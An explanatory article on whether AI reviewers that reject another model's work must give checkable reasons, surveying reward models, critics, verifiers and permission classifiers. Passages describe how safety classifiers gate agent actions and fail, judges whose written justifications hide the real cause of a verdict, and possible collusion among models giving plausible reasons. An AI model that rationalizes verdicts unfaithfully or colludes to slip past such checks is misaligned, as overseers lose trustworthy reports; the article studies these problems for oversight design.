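# Requiring AI Reviewers to Give Reasons When They Reject Another Model's Work

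## How AI reviewers reject work and what counts as a reason

An AI reviewer is an AI system that accepts or rejects the output of another AI model, called the *author model*. Developers rely on reviewers because models now write more code, mathematics and prose than people have time to read. A reviewer might grade a model's answers during training, look for a gap in a proof, comment on a proposed code change, or decide whether a software agent may run a command. Some reviewers explain their verdicts, while others return only a number or a plain "no".

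Whether AI reviewers should have to give a reason that someone else can check when they reject work is an open design question. The answer depends largely on the kind of reviewer, what the rejection triggers, and what counts as a reason.

### Kinds of reviewer

A reward model scores a response, and the score then steers training or selection. The simplest form, the *scalar reward model*, outputs one number and no text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual construction: developers take a language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces a score. A standard way to train it uses pairs of responses that people have compared, and minimises

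−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score of 2.3 from such a model means little until one knows what competing responses got.

A *generative reward model* writes a text, called a *rationale*, before it gives a verdict or score. This usually takes longer than giving only the verdict or score, but people can read the rationale afterwards.

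A low score has different effects at different stages. When a model is answering a user, the system either picks another candidate response or sends the low-scoring one back for revision. When developers assemble training data, they leave the response out of the dataset. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives rewards, a low reward makes the model less likely to produce similar responses.

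*Critics* list defects, and the author model typically receives the list with an instruction to try again. *Verifiers* judge correctness. An answer verifier compares a final answer with a known one. Many answer verifiers are rule-based programs, not AI, but they do the same job as AI reviewers, and researchers have studied their mistakes closely. A proof verifier has to read the whole argument. The one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a system that writes and checks proofs, identifies specific issues in a proof. Its developers added a second check, called meta-verification, to reduce the number of issues the verifier invented.

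Code reviewers comment on proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside change requests a day by October 2025. Its objections are fairly soft rejections, since a change's author can ignore them. Authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

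A permission classifier stops an action before it happens. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a coding agent that wants to step outside its sandbox (the restricted area of the computer where it may work freely) must ask a second agent, which approves or denies the request and returns a rationale. After a denial, the first agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt its work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly puts a classifier in front of each tool call. A blocked action pushes the agent to try a different approach, and repeated blocks eventually prompt the user.

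### Why wrong rejections go unnoticed

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* lets defective work through, and there is a fair chance someone will find out when the work is used and something breaks. A *false rejection* turns away sound work. Most pipelines discard rejected work, so nobody runs or reads it, and the only trace of the mistake is a slightly worse result downstream.

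In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a large set of mathematics problems four times each, and collected some 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then re-examined every answer, and the researchers counted a rejection as false only if both models judged the answer correct. They found 87,000 false rejections, 38.5% of the total. A manual check of 200 of these found one error. Most causes of the false rejections were trivial, such as an answer containing words, a missing space, or an interval where the answer key had an inequality.

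The effect on training was more serious. In the method that Xu and colleagues studied, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If every attempt gets a zero, every signal is also zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the verifier marked every attempt wrong on about 50% of problems, but the true figure was nearer 35%. On about 15% of problems, therefore, the model had found a right answer and got no credit for it.

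How much a rejection is worth as evidence depends on the reviewer's error rates and also on how much of the incoming work is bad. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs, asking for an explanation and a fix with each rejection. On the study's most carefully corrected labels, they rejected 5.9% of the sound programs and accepted 0.8% of the defective ones. Applied to 1,000 programs of which 100 are defective, those rates give the following:

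| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound work (900)** | 847 correct acceptances | 53 false rejections |
| **Defective work (100)** | 1 false acceptance | 99 correct rejections |

The reviewer is wrong about fewer than six sound programs in a hundred, yet 53 of its 152 rejections are mistaken, or 35%. In general, if a share *d* of the work is defective, *f* is the false-rejection rate and *a* the false-acceptance rate, then the share of rejections that are wrong is

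f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − a)d].

If half the programs were defective, less than 6% of the same reviewer's rejections would be wrong. The 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found is a share of rejections, not the share of sound answers that the verifier rejected.

A wrong rejection can go by opposite names, which adds to the confusion. Researchers who study verifiers usually call it a "false negative", because they count a pass as the positive result. People who hunt bugs call it a "false positive" or a false alarm, because the positive result for them is a bug.

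Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work, software tests err mostly by accepting incorrect work, and language models also err more often by accepting. There are exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Another verifier in the survey rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. If that pattern is common, the correct work that reviewers reject is disproportionately work that was difficult to produce.

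Some false rejection is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for automated checks to be over-sensitive during training, where catching mistakes comes first. In deployment they want the opposite, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. They propose reporting a finding only when it is worth the reader's while, and write its value as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

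where P stands for a probability and C for the saving or cost named in brackets. The middle term is where the form of a reason comes in: a complaint that takes an hour to confirm has to be much more reliable, or much more important, than one that takes ten seconds.

### From a bare "no" to a counterexample

A case from Farrag's experiment shows what a good reason can look like. The program was supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The standard method replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, remainder of a ÷ b) and repeats until the second number is zero. The faulty program replaced a with the remainder and left b unchanged.

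The reviewer, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku, rejected the program and traced its execution on 35 and 21. The remainder of 35 ÷ 21 is 14, so gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21). The remainder of 14 ÷ 21 is also 14, so gcd(14, 21) keeps calling itself with the same arguments. Haiku proposed moving the remainder to the second position. The repaired program goes from (35, 21) to (21, 14), (14, 7) and (7, 0), and returns 7.

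Nobody needs to trust Haiku to accept this rejection. A developer can run the program on the two numbers and watch it fail, then look at the line in question and try the repair. Most rejections come with less. Here are six grades of reason, from weakest to strongest, as they might look for the same program:

| Grade of reason | Example | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Reject" | Nothing, short of reviewing the program again |
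| Score | 0.08 | Whether other programs scored higher |
| Category code | "Logic error" | Whether the program has any error of that type |
| General complaint | "The recursion is badly handled" | One part of the program, with no particular fault to confirm |
| Located defect | "The remainder is in the wrong position in the recursive call" | One line, for anyone who can read code |
| Reproducible counterexample | "gcd(35, 21) never finishes; it should return 7" | The failure itself, by running the program |

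The ranking is based on how easily an outsider can test the reason, not on how accurate the reviewer is. A scalar reward model may well be right more often than a critic that produces elaborate counterexamples. The lower grades are also useful. Category codes, for example, are easy to count, and a sudden rise in one can alert a developer to a problem in the author model or the reviewer.

Rejections are easier to prove correct than acceptances. One failed requirement is enough to justify rejecting a piece of work, but work that passes every test may still have a fault that no test covers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on this asymmetry. A rejection is guaranteed to be correct when the work violates an explicit constraint that a program can check, such as a required format. A language model looking for faults may reject valid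 solutions, so its objections also need checking.

Even a counterexample can mislead, because it depends on a belief about what the correct output should be. The correct output is easy to determine for 35 and 21, but it may not be for a large software project. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the reference solution. Other kinds of work, such as essays, hardly allow for counterexamples, and a reviewer that finds an essay dull can at best point to the dull passage.

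### Four properties of a reason

People who ask reviewers to "give reasons" may have any of four properties in mind, and a reason can have some without the others.

A reason is *specific* if it names a particular defect. It is *checkable* if a third party can confirm or refute it without trusting the reviewer. "The second paragraph will bore an expert" is specific enough, but it is hard to check because two experts could disagree about it indefinitely. A reason is *true of the work* if the defect exists. For example, a reviewer might object that a function divides by zero when a list is empty, although an earlier line handles empty lists. That objection is specific and checkable but false, and a developer can dismiss it in a minute because it is checkable.

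A reason can be true without justifying a rejection, as when a code reviewer rejects a working program over a misspelt comment. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore assess a rationale on three counts: whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether the claims together support the verdict.

The fourth property concerns the reviewer more than the work. A reason is *faithful* if it names what actually caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation "rationalized" if it persuades people but cites features that did not produce the decision.

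Suppose a reviewer receives a function with a note saying that an outside contractor wrote it. The reviewer rejects the function because it fails on an empty list, and anyone can confirm this by running it. Now suppose the reviewer accepts the same code when the note names the company's lead engineer instead. The stated reason for the rejection was specific, checkable and true, but the defect was present both times, so the verdict changed because of the note.

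The example is invented, but reviewers do respond to labels like this. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two models 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and attached made-up dates to the answers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, preferred the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Its written justifications cited qualities such as clarity or completeness and never mentioned the dates.

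The bug in the contractor's function is real, so rejecting it is still right. The harm shows up across many decisions, when the reviewer catches contractors' bugs but lets the lead engineer's through. Someone reading the rejections one at a time would find each justified and miss the pattern. Checkable reasons protect authors against invented defects, but they do little against a reviewer that looks harder at some authors' work than at others'.

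### What accountability requires

Calls for reasons often come with calls for accountability, a term that political scientists have defined fairly tightly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not follow, but they have to be possible. Bovens holds that openness alone is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it.

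Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and says there is no accountability without its last part, a sanction. The actor can be whoever is responsible for the system, so the sanction need not fall on the software itself. For Kun, sanctions are meant to steer future behaviour and should normally lead to an update of the AI.

Holding an AI reviewer accountable requires a record of what it rejected and why, someone with the skill and access to check that record, and a consequence for the reviewer if the check finds problems. The reviewer might be retrained, have its threshold changed, or lose the power to reject work without a second opinion. A training pipeline that turns a rejection into a score of zero and deletes the answer doesn't keep the record needed for this check.

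OpenAI's permission reviewer returns a rationale with each verdict. The software lists up to ten recent denials in each thread, and a user who disagrees with one can approve the denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, not similar ones later, and the retry goes back through the same reviewer, which can refuse again. The reviewer's transcripts are kept on the user's machine by default, and OpenAI suggests having its coding agent analyse them before changing the reviewer's policy. A mistaken denial therefore has consequences for the reviewer only if someone does that analysis.

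## Three views on whether a rejection needs a reason

There are three main views on what a reviewer should have to provide with a rejection. On the *grounds view*, a rejection counts only if it gives a checkable ground. On the *error-rate view*, developers should measure how often a reviewer is wrong and leave reasons optional. On the *audit view*, someone should record verdicts and study them in bulk, because some of a reviewer's worst faults show up only across many decisions.

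Only the grounds view has advocates who state it explicitly for AI reviewers. The error-rate view is a reconstruction from how Anthropic tests and defends its permission classifier, though ethicists have argued for something similar in medicine. The audit view is also partly a reconstruction. Researchers have stated its main premise when discussing how to test whether models are independent, but not as a rule for rejections.

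### The grounds view

Computer scientists worked out a version of this idea for ordinary software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) addresses the problem that a user who gives a program an input x usually cannot tell whether the output y is right or has been corrupted by a bug. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a witness w, and a separate, much simpler program called a checker confirms that w proves y correct for x.

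Their first example is a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if one can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and McConnell and colleagues doubt that the user learns anything from that answer alone. A certifying program also returns the colouring if it answers yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of lines if it answers no. Such a loop can't be coloured this way because the colours have to alternate. A loop of five points would run red, green, red, green, red, with a line joining the last red point to the first. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number.

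Producing the witness takes little extra work. The program colours outwards from a starting point and records the point from which it reached each neighbour. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program traces both back to the start, and the two paths and the line together give the odd loop.

A witness is evidence about the graph, so the user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every non-bipartite graph contains one.

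McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and they argue that no other kind is satisfactory for complex tasks. Mehlhorn and Näher adopted the principle after finding a bug in their own widely used library of algorithms. For an AI reviewer, the output y is the verdict "reject" and the witness w is the named defect. When a witness fails the check, the output may be wrong or only the witness may be, so the user trusts neither. Likewise, refuting a reviewer's reason does not prove that the work was sound.

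**Confirming a named defect is easier than finding it.** Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a method for comparing models on this premise in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Even if nobody can certify a whole 50-page proof, a person can often tell whether one disputed step follows from the step before. The method counts an answer as correct unless a critic model claims a specific error and a verifier with a limited budget upholds the claim. A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check, but it has to point to the specific gaps.

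Finding a failure can take far more effort than confirming it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for a matrix calculation that had earned full marks on a benchmark's own tests. The paper's reviewing system tried 4,083 inputs before it found a two-by-two matrix on which the program broke the task's stated requirement. Anyone can confirm that failure with a single run.

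Experiments with people give the premise moderate support. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions from scratch, after comparing two earlier answers, or after also comparing two critiques of those answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination, accuracy was 66%, 83% and 91%. Some of that rise reflects the extra work behind the later stages. When the researchers pooled votes to equalise total effort, the figures were 82%, 87% and 91%, and on a Chinese reading test comparing critiques added nothing. The AI models tested had notable trouble criticising critiques, which matters if another AI is to check the reasons for a rejection. However, *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that models learn to check reported issues more easily than they learn to find them.

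**An author model can repair its work when the reviewer names the defect.** Sun, Chen and colleagues attached their system to an agent, which received counterexamples as it worked. With the system, the agent completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems instead of 8. Its first answer to one of the mathematics problems was off by about e^(−34.6), too little for a numerical check to detect. The system refuted the answer analytically, and the agent corrected it.

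The counterexamples may not account for all of the improvement. On the mathematics and command-line tasks, the system also sent the agent back to work, up to three times, if it tried to stop without passing. An agent told only that it had not yet passed might also have improved somewhat. The work took about ten times as long with the system.

A false reason for rejection can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about circles. The reviewer confidently rejected the answer, citing a theorem about triangles to argue that the number must be smaller, and the author model changed it to 7. For the repair premise to hold, someone has to check the reason before the author model acts on it. *Colombo* (2026), a system in which AI agents do mathematical research,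 includes such a check. A proposed counterexample must satisfy the claim's assumptions and contradict its conclusion.

**A reviewer that must show a defect cannot reject at will.** The effect depends on how strict the rule is. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that judges human reviewers' complaints about papers. To dismiss a complaint, the checker must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program checks that the quotation appears there. The quotation may still be irrelevant, but the checker cannot invent one. *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing computer-checked proofs, has a stricter rule. Its judge's instructions state that "Lack of a certificate is not evidence of falsity," and the judge accepts that a statement is false only if a proof checker has passed a proof of the exact negation or a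 countermodel.

Rules like these would also throw out many correct rejections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), people or models reviewing one weak judge's correct rejections attributed 30–75% of them to luck, depending on the debate format. In those cases, the judge had rejected a wrong answer without doing the work that would justify the rejection. On the grounds view, these rejections should not count, since there is no reason to expect the luck to last, but on the error-rate view they were correct, and discarding them lets wrong answers through.

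When a reviewer suspects a defect but cannot show one, accepting the work may be fine in a benchmark but would be reckless for a command that might delete a database. One solution is a third verdict. Agent-as-a-Verifier counts a refutation only if the evidence is conclusive, and otherwise marks the work "unverified". The reviewer in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which examines proposed counterexamples to mathematical conjectures, can answer "inconclusive". A flaw in the argument for a counterexample is not enough to reject it, because the counterexample may still be right.

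A rejection backed by conclusive evidence can still be wrong. On two tasks, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected the only successful attempt because it had read one clause of the instructions too literally. Anyone who replayed its evidence would have confirmed the test result, and would have had to question how it had interpreted the instructions to find the mistake.

### The error-rate view

Anthropic used measured error rates to defend making its permission classifier the default for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%, a comparison that doesn't depend on whether the classifier gives reasons.

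Anthropic does not argue that reasons are unnecessary, and its classifier in fact returns one with each denial. But the episode shows the appeal of the error-rate view. If one reviewer lets through 11% of dangerous commands and another lets through 86%, it would be strange to prefer the second because it explains itself better. (The experiment measured only false acceptances. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.)

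**Error rates are what matter.** London (2019) defends this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. According to a later article, *"Just" accuracy?*, London points out that doctors are often right to use treatments whose workings they cannot explain, so proven accuracy should come first. The later article disagrees about AI that helps allocate scarce medical resources, because fairness to patients calls for an explanation. A model whose work is rejected has no comparable claim to fairness, although a person whose work or application an AI rejects might.

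Accuracy is also of little use if people ignore the verdict. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a Danish system that monitored emergency calls and raised an alert, without explanation, when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than human dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts. Nobody has established why, and the system's many false alarms may be as much to blame as the lack of explanations. The problem is smaller in an automated pipeline, where a rejection takes effect whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

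**Some real defects are hard to put into words.** Skilled people often make sound judgements that they struggle to explain. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a specialist who decides partly by intuition whom to admit to intensive care. Marro and colleagues concede that their method does not suit subjective evaluation, where there may be no short proof of failure.

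Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, notes that Monte Carlo algorithms, which make random choices and may return a wrong answer, have no certifying counterpart. People use them because they can make the chance of a wrong answer very small, which is the same reasoning as the error-rate view.

It is hard to tell how many defects fall into this category. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), human labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of outputs from the worst models and more than 30% of outputs from the best. Some of those outputs were presumably sound, but others may have had flaws the labellers missed or could not name.

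**Reasons take time and can reassure without informing.** In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same small models as judges with and without written reasoning. Reasoning used far more text. It helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made verdicts worse. The study tested reasoning before a verdict, which is not quite the same as giving a reason. A model can reason at length and return only "no", or decide at once and write a reason afterwards. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when told to give only a verdict.

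The worry about false reassurance comes mostly from medicine. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, warns against requiring explanations of opaque systems, because another model has to produce them after the fact. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes them calling what users gain "ersatz understanding". Clinicians also seem worse at catching major errors in models designed to explain their outputs, according to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*. In reply, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

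These warnings concern explanations of how a system reached its output, so they don't apply to a counterexample, which proves a defect without any claim about the reviewer's inner workings. They do apply to criticism that nobody can test, and a rule requiring reasons could make matters worse if it accepted such criticism.

### The audit view

Some faults appear only across a series of decisions. Suppose two author models each submit 1,000 defective programs to the same reviewer, which rejects 900 from one model and 700 from the other. The reviewer could give a perfect counterexample for all 1,600 rejections and still be biased, because it accepted 100 defective programs from the first model and 300 from the second. An audit therefore needs a record of acceptances as well as rejections.

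Changes over time are just as hard to detect from a single case. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Nobody could have spotted that decline by examining one approval, however carefully the tester justified it. Collusion is even harder to detect, because models that coordinate their verdicts could also give plausible reasons for them.

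In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) most directly state the premise that a model's outputs and explanations can change while its underlying decision process stays the same. They therefore look for hidden dependence in the errors that models share across many tasks.

Some systems already keep the kind of record an audit needs. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of tools for AI-assisted research in economic theory, a final reviewer approves a result, approves it with flags, or rejects it, and the verdict goes into a durable record. The protocol also records when a verifier has looked for faults and found none. It is meant to control the quality of individual results, but an auditor could use its record to study the reviewer.

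The audit view and the error-rate view overlap, since measuring a false-rejection rate requires going back to rejected work. But audits also look for differences that an average can hide. An average false-rejection rate of 5% could mean 2% for each of five author models and 20% for a sixth. Audits may improve the reviewer for future work, but they come too late to help the author model repair the work that was just rejected.

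### Mixed rules

A designer can combine these views. The simplest compromise is to require reasons for rejections but not for acceptances, as Marro and colleagues do. This makes sense because a rejection is easier to prove correct than an acceptance. But it also makes accepting take less effort than rejecting, so a reviewer trained to save effort might learn to accept doubtful work.

Another option is to require written reasoning only for suspicious cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first answers yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. It examines the action again, reasoning in writing, only if the first answer is to block. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduces this to 0.4%. But the second pass raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small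 set of 52 real cases. Written reasoning may not account for the whole change, because the second pass also replaces the instruction to err towards blocking.

Zhang and colleagues built a system that learns when to turn on a judge's reasoning, so that it gets as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average compute below a fixed limit.

One could also require reasons only where a mistaken rejection would be expensive. Let *q* be the probability that a rejection is wrong, *s* the chance that checking its reason would expose the mistake, *L* the cost of losing the sound work, and *k* the cost of writing and checking the reason. Leaving aside its value for repairs, the reason is worth requiring if

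q × s × L > k.

In the earlier code-review example, 35% of rejections were wrong when a tenth of the programs were defective. If checking the reasons exposes half of the wrong rejections, and each wrong rejection wastes two hours of work, a reason is worth up to 21 minutes. When half the programs were defective, fewer than 6% of rejections were wrong, so a reason is worth less than four minutes.

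A fourth possibility is to require reasons for a random sample of rejections. With 2,000 rejections, a 5% sample would leave only 100 reasons to check. However, asking for a reason before the verdict may lead the reviewer to judge those cases differently from the other 95%, while asking afterwards may produce a justification that had nothing to do with the verdict.

### The questions that divide the views

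Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. **Can reviewers state the flaws they detect?** If they often recognise bad work without being able to name the fault, requiring grounds throws away good rejections.
2. **Does asking for a reason change what gets rejected?** It might make reviewers more careful, or steer them towards defects that are easy to describe.
3. **Do stated reasons reveal the cause of a rejection?** The grounds view can survive a "no", provided the defects are real. Anyone hoping to detect bias by reading reasons cannot.
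4. **Can people or other models check reasons reliably, and can training make reasons sounder?** Without affordable checks, a false ground may do more harm than a bare "no".
5. **Can anyone get a useful reason out of a reward model that outputs only a number?** If not, the grounds view would bar a common kind of reviewer from rejecting anything on its own.
6. **How common are favouritism, shared errors and collusion among models?** The more common they are, the less a stack of individually sound rejections proves.
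7. **Can developers estimate how much rejected work was sound?** The error-rate view depends on this entirely.
8. **Can they detect when a reviewer's standards have drifted?** An error rate measured in January may be wrong by June.
9. **What has happened where reasons were compulsory?** Courts, public agencies and other institutions have long experience of giving reasons, including reasons that nobody reads.

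## Whether reviewers can state the flaws they detect

Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but would struggle to explain why a photograph of a cat doesn't show a dog. If AI reviewers judge work in a similar way, a rule requiring reasons would throw out many of their correct rejections. The number would depend on how often reviewers detect flaws they can't put into words.

### Comparing a model's scores with its criticisms

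The cat example comes from the 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders and other OpenAI researchers proposed a way to measure this gap. They trained language models to do several jobs on the same questions, including answering them, estimating the probability that an answer has a flaw, and criticising the answer. Because the same model did all of these jobs, if it could recognise a mistake in one, it should in principle have been able to use that knowledge in the others. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting.

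It is not obvious how to compare a probability with a paragraph of criticism. The researchers used each of them to choose between answers, and then looked at how good the chosen answers were:

- *Generator (G).* Take one answer from the model and measure its average quality.
- *Discriminator (D).* Take N answers, keep the one to which the model gives the lowest probability of a flaw, and measure its quality.
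- *Critic (C).* Take N answers and have the model criticise each. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how severe it is. Keep the answer with the least damaging criticism, and measure its quality.

The main results used N = 2. One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen answer to a random one from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. G always scores 50% on this measure. D and C can score at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75%, because even a perfect selector wins only half the time and ties the other half, when the random answer is the better of the two.

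The important quantity is D minus C. If D were 65% and C were 60%, the model's scores would contain information about quality that its criticisms lacked, and a rule requiring reasons would lose that information.

On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same size as the models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms but also became better at telling good answers from bad. Showing people eight criticisms of each answer instead of one raised C, though C still seemed lower than D. The gap was also positive on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where a valid criticism names a condition that the answer fails to satisfy.

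On addition and a reading-comprehension task, however, the gap was negative, as if the models could explain flaws they could not detect. This is probably because C on these tasks relies on a program that correctly determines whether each criticism is valid, while D relies on the model's own estimate.

Suppose the question is 505579 + 900050, and the two answers are 1,405,629, which is right, and 1,505,629. The critic has to object to a digit in each answer. The program dismisses any objection to the right answer. If the critic says that the sixth digit from the right in the wrong answer should be 4, the program upholds the objection and the right answer wins. Now suppose a critic can't tell which answer is wrong, but finds the wrong digit 60% of the time when told to look for one. It would choose correctly 80% of the time, because it would make a valid objection 60% of the time and be right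 by luck in half of the remaining cases. A discriminator that can't tell which answer is wrong would choose correctly 50% of the time.

The same help was available on the summaries, where people checked the criticisms, so the gap there may be larger than it looked. The researchers suspected that C would fall below D on the simple tasks if the model had to judge its own criticisms, but they did not test this. They also pointed out that the outside check is a real advantage of having a person involved. A reviewer who is unsure can propose a defect and let someone else decide whether it is there.

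The gap may also overstate how often models detect flaws they don't state, because a discriminator may pick up on things that aren't flaws. The researchers suggest that one could recognise a particular human labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's answers tend to have more mistakes. That would raise D without the model having noticed any flaw in the answer. A rule that blocked such a rejection would be blocking a judgement about the labeller, even if that judgement happened to be accurate.

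### CriticGPT and longer critiques

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code. Someone reading a criticism of ordinary code may not know whether it is right or what it missed. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

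The contractors, who knew where the bug was, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that reward model. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

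The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized, so the comparison slightly favors it.

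Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. Their system wrote 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + k × number of highlighted passages.

A larger k produces longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. The researchers did not know which value of k would be best for training. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, a better result than it could reach by itself at any value of k.

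It is hard to say whether a reviewer "can" state a flaw, because the answer depends on how many complaints it is allowed to list. A reviewer allowed ten complaints will name more real defects than one allowed a single complaint, but someone then has to sort the real defects from the rest.

The CriticGPT evaluation provides little evidence about flaws that are hard to explain, because a person had already described every bug in it. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not study such bugs.

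### Why a correct verdict says little about the critique

Early benchmarks for critics had a model criticise a solution and say whether it was correct. If the verdict was right, the critique counted as good. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people read critiques from one of these benchmarks and judge their quality directly:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Good critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% |
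| **Poor critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The verdict was right for 79% of the good critiques and 86% of the poor ones. Grading by verdict would have put the poor critiques slightly ahead. (The figures include acceptances, so they don't show how many correct rejections came with a poor reason.)

In RealCritic, a model criticises a solution and then writes a corrected one, and the critique scores a point if the corrected answer is right. About half of the original solutions are right, so a model that changed nothing would score roughly 50%. Across eight sets of questions, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 65.6%, and five other models averaged between 55.1% and 61.0%. All six scored below 50% on a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o scored 30.5% on that set, so it must have changed many more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

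This method measures whether a critique is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it names the flaw. A model may ignore the original solution and solve the problem again, though Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to limit this. A critique can also name the right flaw and still be followed by a failed repair.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead scored critics on whether they could locate errors. The critic reads a mathematical solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or says that there is none. The score combines the share of wrong solutions in which it finds the right step with the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Training on about 4,500 long critiques, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a small model's average score from 34.1 to 67.1. Its critiques also raised the accuracy of a model ten times its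 size from 77% to 82% on a set of mathematics problems. Lack of training therefore explains some of the small model's low original score, but it is unclear from the scores whether the untrained model missed the errors or only failed to locate them.

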